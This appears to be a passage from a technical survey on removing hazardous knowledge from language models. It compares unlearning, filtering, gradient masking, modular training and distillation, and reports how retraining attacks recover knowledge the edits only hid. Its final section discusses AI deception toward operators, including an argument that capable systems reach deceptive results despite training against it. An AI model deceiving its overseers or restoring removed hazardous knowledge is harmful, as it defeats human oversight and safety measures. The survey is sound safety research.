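The *recovery rate* is the edited network's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original network's accuracy on V after the same retraining. If the edited network scores 57% and the original scores 65%, the recovery rate is 57/65, or about 0.88.

With four options, however, random guessing scores 25% on average. Subtracting that from both figures gives a corrected recovery rate of (57 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 0.80. The correction matters most when the network has recovered little knowledge. In this example, a network that guessed at random would have a raw recovery rate of 0.38 and a corrected rate of zero.

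Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, the model that had never seen the birthdays could have a raw rate of about 0.31. A rate below 0.35 may therefore mean that the edit removed nearly all of the original model's knowledge of the birthdays.

The baseline can also be well above 25%. Retraining on multiple-choice questions could teach a network to choose the longest option, a strategy that O'Brien and colleagues found scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. With 46% as the baseline, the recovery rate in the example falls to (57 − 46)/(65 − 46), or 0.58. Measuring the baseline is safer than assuming it, and can be done by taking a network that never learned the facts and retraining it on the same questions.

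Deeb and Roger suspect that facts taught by fine-tuning are easier to remove because fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments on invented authors or people will tend to overstate how well a method removes hazardous knowledge. The researchers tested only one dataset of this kind, though, and the result was fragile. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the gradient difference and incorrect answers methods.

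### Broken models and untouched ones

A network can fail to regain knowledge because the edit has damaged it too badly to answer anything. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, edited Llama 3.1 with a range of methods and retrained the results with a fixed budget. These are five of them, with losses given as a share of the original accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy lost on hazard questions | Accuracy lost on adjacent subjects | Perplexity on ordinary text, relative to the original | Accuracy regained by retraining |
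|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.1% | 1.6% | unchanged | about 0 points |
| RMU | 48% | 28% | unchanged | 27 points |
| Adaptive-RMU | 54% | 49% | unchanged | 30 points |
| Gradient difference | 55% | 59% | about 100 times | 0–1 points |
| Gradient ascent | 55% | 57% | about 1,000 times | 0–1 points |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Gradient ascent left its model unable to predict ordinary English, so its large apparent advantage in durability over RMU, judged from the last column alone, is misleading. ATU also regains nothing, because it removed nothing. Ataee and Triantafillou detect both problems by measuring how much the edit changed the model's sensitivity to its parameters on hazardous, adjacent and general text. A large change on general text indicates a broken model, and almost no change on any of the three indicates an untouched one. They tried only one strength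 of retraining, so stronger retraining might have revived the broken models too.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, produced a similar illusion with random noise. Adding noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 56.2%, and retraining lowered it by another 2.7 points. The same retraining lowered the score of a model edited with their own unlearning method by 1.2 points. Judged by the change after retraining alone, noise was the more robust method.

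An evaluator can detect the untouched model from its recovery rate, which is close to one because the model scores about as well as the original. The recovery rate does not reveal the broken model, which scores at chance and appears to have forgotten everything. The evaluator therefore also has to check the scores on the retain and adjacent sets.

### Retraining that is too weak

The evaluator can also get a false result by retraining the model badly. The result depends heavily on the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and on the learning rate, which sets the size of those changes.

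Some edits are designed to resist relearning by a particular optimiser. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method for slowing relearning by gradient descent. When the evaluators retrained edited image generators with Adam, a more common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the pictures closely resembled the original model's. The new method was about as vulnerable to this retraining as the existing ones.

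Learning rates matter just as much. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) used several well-known methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama 3, then retrained the model on 1,020 WMDP questions and tested it on another 255. Some edits slowed relearning, but only at small learning rates, and none prevented it when the search covered a wide enough range of rates. Part of that recovery may be ordinary learning, because different questions in the full WMDP set sometimes rely on the same information. Deeb and Roger removed such questions from their version for this reason. They also found that RepNoise, a method built to resist fine-tuning, failed after a longer search over learning rates and training times.

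The choice of retraining text can also change the test's result. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces K-FADE, an unlearning method that withstood retraining on Wikipedia text better than two older methods. Retraining on documents related to the removed subject still reversed the unlearning.

Before trusting a negative result, an evaluator can try the same retraining on a network known to contain hidden facts, like the one Deeb and Roger built. If the retraining can't recover those facts, its failure on another network is very weak evidence that no facts are hidden there.

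### Slow relearning without removal

Slow relearning is ambiguous even with a strong optimiser, because the network may lack the knowledge or the edit may have made the subject harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a case of this while training language models from scratch, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They first filtered out the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. In some models they also suppressed medicine during pretraining by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that raised the model's error on some of the removed documents.

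They then trained each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted held-out papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. The results below are for models with about one billion parameters. The middle column gives the increase in error on the correct answers to medical questions, relative to the unfiltered model, before any retraining:

| How the model was made | Increase in error on medical answers | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
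|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual medical words | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model needed about 20 times as much medical text as the model trained without the filtered documents. Some of this difference may be real ignorance, because the filtered model could still learn some medicine from the remaining text, and suppression may have removed that knowledge as well. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the difference comes from leftover knowledge or from how the network organises its representations. Suppression also trains the network to make bad predictions about medicine, which it probably has to unlearn before it can make good ones.

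Scores before retraining were a poor guide to how quickly the models relearned. The model edited with RMU started with the lowest score of the four on medical questions, yet it caught up about fourteen times faster than the suppressed model.

Obstruction is useful in itself to a developer who plans to publish a model's weights, because misuse then requires more training. The extra training in this case is still small, since two million tokens are about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, and every model eventually caught up. Obstruction also gives less assurance than removal, because someone may find a way of training that avoids it.

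Relearning more slowly than a network that never had the property is therefore also a warning sign. *UNO* (2025) compares edited image generators with ones retrained from scratch without the unwanted class. After 50 steps of further training on 20 examples, the edited generators of handwritten digits produced the unwanted digit less often than the retrained one did, which suggests obstruction or damage. With celebrity faces, every edited generator produced the unwanted class more often than the retrained one, which indicates leftover information. Each figure comes from a single run and 128 generated pictures, so small differences mean little. Still, an evaluator who checked only whether the generators relearned too readily would have passed the digit generators, even though they also behaved differently from a network that had never learned the class.

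### Methods that have survived retraining

Since 2025, several teams have reported edits that survive tests of this kind. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to respond "No idea" to 100 questions about five obscure historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. Their method, JensUn, uses a measure of error with an upper limit, which keeps the early updates from damaging the rest of the model. They asked each question in many different ways, none of them multiple-choice, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model answered every version incorrectly. The original model answered 76% of the questions correctly in at least one version, and the edited model answered none correctly.

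They then retrained the edited model on the answers for two of the topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 5% of those questions after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. In another experiment, they unlearned 20 facts about Salem and retaught up to ten of them, and the model regained at most one of the others. These results are strong because such answers are hard to guess. But the results depend on how long the unlearning lasts. Retraining on the retain set brought back 23% of the answers after 200 steps of unlearning, but only 3% after 400.

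Two later teams tried to explain why most edits are easy to undo. When a network processes text about a subject, its activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. The few high-variation directions tend to represent general content, such as common words or the idea of a virus. One team, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), found in *RepSelect* that existing unlearning methods make a large share of their changes along these directions. Retraining also changes the network along them, so it easily reverses the unlearning. Their method avoids these directions and edits ones more specific to the forget set.

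Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, reached a similar diagnosis and derived an approximate formula for how much of an edit retraining reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² t)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 99% of the edit along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second. But the formula also implies that 100 times as much retraining would reverse 99% along the second, so on its own it predicts only a long delay. Xiao and colleagues also argue that updates along the minor directions tend to cancel out over many examples, so even unlimited retraining couldn't reliably restore them. Both arguments rely on a linear approximation to training.

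Their experiments use Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1. The arrows show accuracy on the forgotten facts after unlearning, then accuracy on held-out facts after retraining:

| Facts | Original model | RMU | Best new combination | General exam score after the new edit (originally 65.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7 → 54.6% | 25.9 → 31.6% | 64.7% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7 → 49.8% | 22.8 → 26.4% | 64.5% |
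| Years | 68.4% | 33.0 → 64.3% | 25.9 → 30.9% | 63.8% |

RMU's corrected recovery rate on biology is about 0.64 and the new combination's is 0.04, using 25% as the baseline and the original model's score without retraining as the comparison. Much of the improvement comes from an earlier technique by two of the *RepSelect* researchers, which the combination includes. With that technique but without the new one, held-out accuracy on biology was already down to 29.7%.

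Sondej and colleagues tested knowledge and dispositions in three models. They allowed every method the same small change in the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. They then retrained for ten passes on examples that appeared in neither the forget set nor the test set, and reported results from the point where this attack was most successful. Their method reduced the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as older methods did. This ratio can make the improvement look larger than it is, because the older methods achieved so little. If one method lowers a probability from 0.50 to 0.49 and another lowers it to 0.40, the second reduction is ten times larger, but most of the original probability remains.

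Neither team's headline results show whether the developer can keep the adjacent set. Both teams measure lost abilities on Wikipedia text and MMLU, and the MMLU average can hide a collapse in virology. Researchers who reported a wider range of abilities have sometimes found large losses. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues set selected weights to zero to remove facts about invented authors from a one-billion-parameter model. Further training on the retain set brought back very little, but the edited model scored only 0.38 for retained abilities, compared with 0.60 for a model that had never learned the facts.

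### Dispositions and the held-out test

The test on held-out facts does not carry over easily to dispositions, because a network can learn to be abusive in general from a few abusive replies, whereas it cannot infer one birthday from another. If an edited network becomes abusive in new situations after retraining, it may have recovered an old tendency or learned a new one. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same limit for skills such as programming. Sondej and colleagues' results for flattery and abuse are therefore good evidence about how hard the behaviour is to bring back, but weaker evidence about what remains in the weights.

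The amount of retraining also matters a great deal. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports on a model edited to resist the return of deceptive behaviour. After retraining on ten examples, the behaviour appeared in 2.2% and 3.3% of held-out cases in two runs. After 25 examples, it appeared in 88.3%. An evaluator who stopped at ten would have judged the edit a success. But a model that had never been deceptive might also learn the behaviour from 25 examples, so without testing such a model, an evaluator can't tell how much of the 88.3% comes from recovering the original behaviour.

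### What a recovery proves

If an edited network regains facts that the retraining could not have taught it, the edit hid those facts rather than removing them. The editing method failed, but this doesn't show that the knowledge is inseparable.

Deeb and Roger's results count against the explanation that the edit failed because the target was too entangled with abilities the developer wanted to keep. They repeated their experiments with less and less protection for the retain set. In one series, they applied RMU to historical dates so aggressively that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still brought most of the dates back. The facts stayed in the weights even when the edit was free to damage other abilities, so the need to protect those abilities can't have been the main obstacle.

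A single failed edit can be misleading. In Xiao and colleagues' results, the same network's score on hazardous biology recovered to 49.8% after RMU but only to 26.4% after another edit. A developer who had tried only RMU might have concluded that the knowledge was inseparable, even though the other edit could nearly eliminate the recovery with little loss on a general exam.

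## Comparing with models trained to keep the property apart

Every test so far has started from a trained network. If every edit to that network fails, the cause may be how it was trained, since ordinary training lets hazardous and harmless biology share any parameters that reduce the error. Checking this requires training another network that never learns the property, or learns it only in parameters set aside for it, and then measuring what else that network lacks.

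If a comparison network lacks the property but has all the abilities that must be preserved, it is a counterexample to the claim that the property is inseparable from the task. If it also lacks a neighbouring ability, the result is ambiguous, because that ability may depend on the property or may be missing only because training withheld text needed to learn it.

We can use a comparison network to refute claims only about abilities it has. We can learn little about a model that can plan experiments from a small model that has never learned virology and can't do much else.

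Hazardous knowledge is the easiest property to test in this way, because developers can identify many of the documents that teach it.

### Leaving the documents out

The simplest comparison network is one that never reads the hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models on filtered data, and the models withstood long retraining on hazardous biology with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filter used key terms that a language model had listed from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter version dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training. In the final phase, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the stricter version would have dropped, so it removed about 5% of the documents instead of 9.4%.

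Retraining on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. We should expect this if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

The team found no loss on other subjects when every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Because the total was equal, a larger share of the filtered models' training covered those subjects. This is the right comparison for a developer with a fixed budget. But if the removed documents had also been useful for other subjects, the extra training could hide a small loss.

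*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests whether filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents preserves more neighbouring knowledge. If an article about growing vegetables mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and biology as the neighbouring knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text in which a blank marker replaced individual medical tokens, and didn't train the models to predict those tokens.

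In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced performance on biology less than filtering documents did, for the same reduction in performance on medicine. So at least some of the damage from document filtering comes from its coarseness, rather than from biology depending on medicine. The largest models filtered by token scored around chance on two medical exams and slightly lower in biology, with no loss in other subjects. The lower biology scores may mean that biology depends a little on medicine, or that the filter removed some biology by mistake.

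Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. The largest model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model. A developer who wants a model to refuse a subject therefore doesn't have to teach it the subject. But the filtered models were worse at telling one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse questions about one removed field while discussing another.

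### Setting parameters aside

Filtering works only as well as the developer can identify the documents to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but that 56% of the documents it then flags are harmless. The paper's alternative is *selective gradient masking*, which Wybitul and colleagues used to train models with different degrees of entanglement. It belongs to a family of methods called *gradient routing*, which control which parameters each piece of text can change. It is also a form of *modular training*, because the developer can later delete the parameters that learned the chosen text.

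Shilov and colleagues likewise trained a small model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target:

1. Set aside a small part of every layer for biology. In this model, it was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons.
2. Sort the articles into three groups. One holds the articles labelled as biology. Another holds a tenth of the remaining articles, labelled as not biology. The rest go into an unlabelled group.
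3. On biology articles, run the whole network and compute the gradients as usual, but replace the gradients of all the ordinary parameters with zero. Only the part set aside for biology changes.
4. On articles labelled as not biology, switch off the biology part while the network runs. The ordinary parameters learn to manage without it.
5. On unlabelled articles, train the whole network normally.
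6. After training, set the biology part to zero permanently.

The unlabelled group exists because no classifier finds all the biology text. Once the biology part starts to specialise, biology text that the classifier missed also changes mainly that part, even though nothing forces it to. Researchers call this *absorption*.

To measure absorption, the team trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the ordinary parameters. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

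For the Wikipedia models, the team measured how much retraining each one needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model:

| How the model lost biology | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
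| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model needed about seven times as much biology text as the model edited with RMU. Masking also made training less efficient. The paper reports this loss of efficiency as 6% of compute in one place and 5% in another.

The masked model's small advantage over filtering out biology articles may not be real. The masked model was slightly worse at predicting general text, and a weaker model takes longer to learn anything. The team therefore compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models predicted general text equally well. In the later stages of retraining, the masked model learned biology at the same pace as the filtered model that had missed only the biology articles.

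The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that neighbouring subjects depend on biology. The narrower filter kept every article labelled as medicine, chemistry or earth science in the training text, yet the resulting model predicted such articles worse than the unfiltered model did. The removed biology articles must therefore have been helping. The masked model did worse still on these subjects, though better than the model trained without articles on them. Prediction error doesn't measure how many medical questions such a model would get wrong, and these models were too small for a meaningful test on the WMDP questions.

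### Modules that can be switched off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to several hazardous subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network, alongside a large core that is always active. On virology text, the core and the virology module run together, but the module always learns from the text while the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text, the core sometimes runs with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that it works equally well with or without one. Switching off the virology module after training is meant to leave a network like one that was never trained on virology text.

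The team measured the result with a *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to match this model's loss) / (the ordinary model's full training)

A model with a ratio of 0.60 on virology predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. A ratio of 1 means it predicts as well as the fully trained ordinary model. The ratio for a removed subject doesn't fall to zero, because most words in a virology paper are ordinary English. For example, a model trained on children's stories with one category filtered out still had a ratio of 0.65 on that category. GRAM's ratio was 0.61, so it removed about as much as filtering did.

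A more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The training text contained 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering performed about equally well on general text, on the subjects to be kept and on the subjects to be removed. GRAM produced the full range of models in one training run, while filtering needed five.

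The methods differed much more when half the training text had no labels. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. A filter has to treat unlabelled virology as general text, so the network learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module probably absorbs much of this text, although Roland and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly. So finding the property in a filtered model doesn't show that the task requires it, because the filter may have missed too many documents.

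A compute ratio is useful for comparing methods on the same test, but much less so across studies. Rathi and Radford's slowdown of 7,000 times corresponds to a ratio of about 0.00014, far below the 0.60 here, but the measurements are very different. Rathi and Radford removed non-medical words from their test text, whereas a virology paper consists largely of words that any model can learn elsewhere. They also had labels for all the training text.

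Roland and colleagues then trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. At larger sizes, models trained with filtering or GRAM fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly the general patterns of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject.

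The removed subjects also became harder to bring back by retraining, but this is weaker evidence because the team used half a million tokens for every size of model, which is a much smaller share of a large model's original training than of a small one's. The team also ran the experiment only once at each of the two largest sizes.

GRAM removes all of virology, which is easier than removing only the hazardous part. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when the target overlaps substantially with desired abilities, clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method". We can't learn from their experiments how often this happens, because they didn't try to keep knowledge of vaccine research while removing knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous.

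### Moving knowledge within a trained network

Retraining a large model is expensive, so it would be useful to separate the knowledge in an existing one. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this with *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5, one of the three open models they used, has 35 billion parameters and 256 experts in each layer, of which the router picks eight for each token.

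Their method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts:

1. Count how often the router sends hazardous text and general text to each expert. In every layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. The copies will be removable.
2. Weaken the originals of those eight experts.
3. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can't change the original experts. General text can't use or change the removable ones. Penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the removable experts and general text elsewhere.
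4. Delete the removable experts.
5. Apply a light version of RMU to the experts that remain.

The clean-up with RMU is essential. The original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% on the WMDP biology questions, and deleting the removable experts lowered this only to 62.9%. About two thirds of the original score above the 25% expected from guessing remained, because some of the knowledge was still in the original experts and some was in parameters that every token uses. The clean-up lowered the score to 32.4%.

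Deleting the removable experts did have a specific effect. In Intern-S2, another of the models, it lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, whereas deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%.

The team then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers. For REX, they first put the removable experts back, so that the router could send related text to them during the fine-tuning, and deleted them again at the end. They also fine-tuned a model without putting the experts back:

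| Version of Qwen3.5 | Biology score before fine-tuning | Biology score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, with the removable experts attached during fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, with the removable experts already deleted | 32.4% | 63.0% |

The 42.8% applies when a developer fine-tunes the complete model before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the removable experts, so the 63.0% is closer to what their fine-tuning could restore. That is well below the result for RMU alone, but still a large recovery. The fine-tuning text contained no life sciences material, so neither figure measures the effect of deliberately retraining the model on biology.

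REX also removed a great deal of related knowledge. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's accuracy on ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on all other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. In the cybersecurity experiment, accuracy on four computer science subjects fell from 81.8% to 58.5%. The overall exam score fell by only 1.7 points because those four subjects make up 3% of the questions.

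In Intern-S2, applying the same clean-up without moving any knowledge left accuracy on the neighbouring biology and health subjects at 85.8%, compared with 88.7% originally and 68.2% after REX. But fine-tuning then brought the hazard score back to 81.0%, almost the original level. REX removed hazardous knowledge more durably, keeping the score to 55.0% after the same fine-tuning, with the removable experts attached.

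We would expect this pattern if hazardous and ordinary biology were inseparable in these networks. It doesn't establish that they are, because both methods used general web text to represent all the knowledge to be kept. A version that explicitly protected medicine and introductory biology might do better.

### Distilling an unlearned network

A developer can also train a new network on the outputs of an edited one, a process called *distillation*. Lee and colleagues had found that a randomly initialised network could copy the outputs of an English-only model without becoming quick to learn Korean. Developers seldom have such a clean model to copy, so the team next tried copying one that had merely unlearned the target:

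1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the trained network.
2. Start a new network of the same design with random parameters.
3. Train the new network to reproduce the edited network's outputs on unlabelled text.

The new network learns only from the edited network's outputs, so it shouldn't acquire knowledge that doesn't show in them. The results support this. When retrained on the removed ability, the new network recovered it much more slowly than the edited one, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network trained on filtered text. This held for removing Korean while keeping English, and for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

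The new network also copies whatever damage the unlearning did. In the arithmetic experiment, the model edited with RMU answered only 62% of addition and subtraction problems correctly and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. With another method, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the RMU model improved on RMU alone, but the result was not as good as with the better teacher.

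To save compute, the team developed a version called UNDO, which damages the edited network and then repairs it by distillation:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the edited network's parameters, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old parameters left). More damage makes the target harder to relearn, but the repair takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the target was as hard to relearn after UNDO as it was for a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered text. UNDO used 60–80% of the compute of training from scratch and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

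UNDO therefore covers the range between editing a network and replacing it. At the 60–80% setting, it uses too much compute to count as an edit under the definition of separability. Success at this setting is evidence against the property being inseparable from the task, but much weaker evidence that the developer could have removed the property from the original parameters.

The team also tried UNDO on hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2, an open model with two billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on the general exam. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team suspects it distilled for too short a time, on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. If so, a developer with more compute should get a better result, but nobody has shown that yet for hazardous knowledge.

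### Neighbours and stand-ins

Taken together, these experiments are strong evidence that broad subjects are not inseparable from general language ability. A network can write English and answer questions about law or physics without knowing medicine or virology. The evidence about nearby subjects is much thinner:

| Comparison | Nearest abilities measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | high-school and college biology | no observed loss |
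| Token filtering of medicine (Rathi and Radford) | biology | slight loss |
| Selective gradient masking of biology (Shilov and colleagues) | medicine, chemistry and earth science | more loss than from filtering out biology alone |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | general web text, papers and code, as one average | little loss |
| REX on Qwen3.5 (Jin and colleagues) | ten biology and health subjects | fell from 86.9% to 66.9% |
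| UNDO on Gemma 2 (Lee and colleagues) | a general exam, as one average | 4.88% lower |

The two comparisons that report only averages could hide a large loss in one neighbouring subject. In the others, the loss seems to depend on how close the neighbour is and how precisely the method selects its target. None of the comparisons separately measures vaccine development or the other neighbouring subjects that matter most for hazardous virology.

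The stand-ins also make the task easier, because medicine, Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles are whole subjects or languages with many distinctive words. Hazardous knowledge is usually a small part of a subject and shares its vocabulary with the harmless part. Cybersecurity may be harder still. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely intertwined with beneficial ones, and gives offensive hacking and defensive security as an example. The fall in computer science scores under REX suggests this worry is justified, at least for that method.

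Results from models that companies have released are harder to interpret because there is usually no matched model to compare them with. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded some viral genomes from its training data. Other researchers later found that fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so the fine-tuned model might have matched an unfiltered version or still been far behind it.

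### Larger models and reasoning from first principles

The largest model any of these teams trained from scratch had 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers stopped training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions. The leading models are far more capable. REX has worked on larger models, but it starts from networks that have already learned the hazardous material, so it can't show what a large network would be like if it had never learned that material.

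Encouragingly, both Rathi and Radford's filtered models and those trained with GRAM fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subject as model size increased. Results from actual products may be less favourable, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions a study in which one filtering method was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI.

Capable models may also work out what the filter removed. Suppose a network was never trained on text about how a particular mutation affects a virus, but has learned how the relevant protein binds to cells and how mutations change a protein's shape. If it reasons well enough, it may infer the effect. A filter can't prevent this without also removing the general biology. The same review notes that language models have shown a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from pieces scattered through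 their training data, and raises the question of whether unsafe abilities could emerge from filtered text.

The existing scaling results don't settle this, because they mostly measure how well a model predicts text. A model could be poor at predicting virology papers because their names and terms are unfamiliar, and still derive a useful answer after long reasoning. The WMDP questions aren't a good test either, since many of them ask for specific findings that nobody could derive.

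A better experiment would train two large models that differ only in the filter, give both plenty of time to reason, and test them on questions whose answers follow from the retained biology but aren't stated in it. If the filtered model answered as well as the unfiltered one, that knowledge would be inseparable from the combination of the retained facts and the ability to reason from them, so the developer could remove it only by giving up some of one or the other. If the filtered model did worse, the result would apply only to models that reason no better than that one.

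So far, the small comparison models show that ordinary language ability doesn't require hazardous knowledge, but expert-level biological reasoning might still require it.

### Combining the results

The table below combines the comparison with the results of editing and retraining. When several different methods have failed, a measured overlap makes "inseparable in this network" more believable, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis on its own. "Keeps the adjacent set" means keeps it within the stated tolerance.

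| Edits to the original network | Retraining the edited network | Comparison network | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit removes the property and keeps the adjacent set | The property returns no faster or further than in the comparison network | Lacks the property | Separable at the stated tolerances |
| An edit seems to remove the property and keeps the adjacent set | Facts absent from the retraining data return | Lacks the property and keeps the adjacent set | Method failure: the edit hid the property |
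| An edit seems to remove the property | The property returns much more slowly than in the comparison network | Lacks the property | Obstruction or damage: test general abilities and try other ways of retraining |
| One method damages the adjacent set | Any result | Lacks the property and keeps the adjacent set | Method failure: try a method that protects the adjacent set |
| Several unlike methods all hide the property or damage the adjacent set | Hidden knowledge returns wherever the adjacent set survived | Lacks the property and keeps the adjacent set | Probably inseparable in this network: consider training a new one |
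| Several unlike methods fail in the same way | Any result | Still has the property | Undecided: check whether the filter missed documents or the network inferred the property from other text |
| Several unlike methods fail in the same way | Any result | Loses the same adjacent ability, even when trained on all the text about it | Possibly inseparable from the task: look for a proof or a counterexample |
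| Any result | Any result | Any result, but the facts that must stay logically imply the target | Inseparable from the task as specified: change the specification |
| Several unlike methods fail | Any result | Nobody can build one, because the property comes from no identifiable part of the data | Undecided between inseparable in this network and inseparable from the task |

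## Working through deception

Ordinary writing contains so much deception that a developer can't filter it out of the training text and still expect the network to understand people. With no network trained on filtered text to compare against, most of the evidence comes from editing trained models and from training that changes how often they deceive.

The word also covers several targets. Suppose a shop uses a language model to sell a vacuum cleaner whose battery lasts 20 minutes. If the manager tells the model to claim that the battery lasts an hour, and it does so, the model is *lying on instruction*. If the manager asks only for more sales and the model comes up with the false claim itself, it is *deceiving towards a goal*. Both rely on a *capacity to deceive*, the ability to work out which statements would mislead a customer. Each target needs its own specification:

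| Target | Forget set | Adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | requests to state something false as fact | writing fiction, playing a role, explaining a mistaken belief |
| Deceiving towards a goal | tasks where misleading someone would pay, with no instruction to do so | persuading with true claims, keeping a confidence |
| Capacity to deceive | questions about what would mislead a particular person | teaching, spotting fraud, predicting misunderstandings |

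Safety researchers worry most about deception in pursuit of a goal, because a model can deceive this way without being told to. Lies told on instruction are much easier to produce in an experiment, so many studies use them instead.

### Deceptive results from harmless steps

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that training a network to avoid deceptive thoughts would stop working as the network became more capable. His argument has these steps:

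1. Misleading its operators would often help an AI system achieve its objectives. This is a fact about the system's situation, and it holds even if nothing inside the system represents deception.
2. A capable system has general methods for noticing useful facts and acting on them, such as simplifying a plan to look for flaws, or translating a problem into a more familiar form.
3. Training against deception teaches the system to drop lines of thought that resemble the ones its developers penalised.
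4. General methods can combine in ways that never came up in training, and some combinations bring the benefits of deception without any step that resembles a penalised thought.
5. The developers can't remove the general methods, because the system needs them for its ordinary work.
6. A capable system will therefore tend to arrive at deceptive results, unless deception really wouldn't help it or the developers understand its reasoning well enough to catch each new combination.

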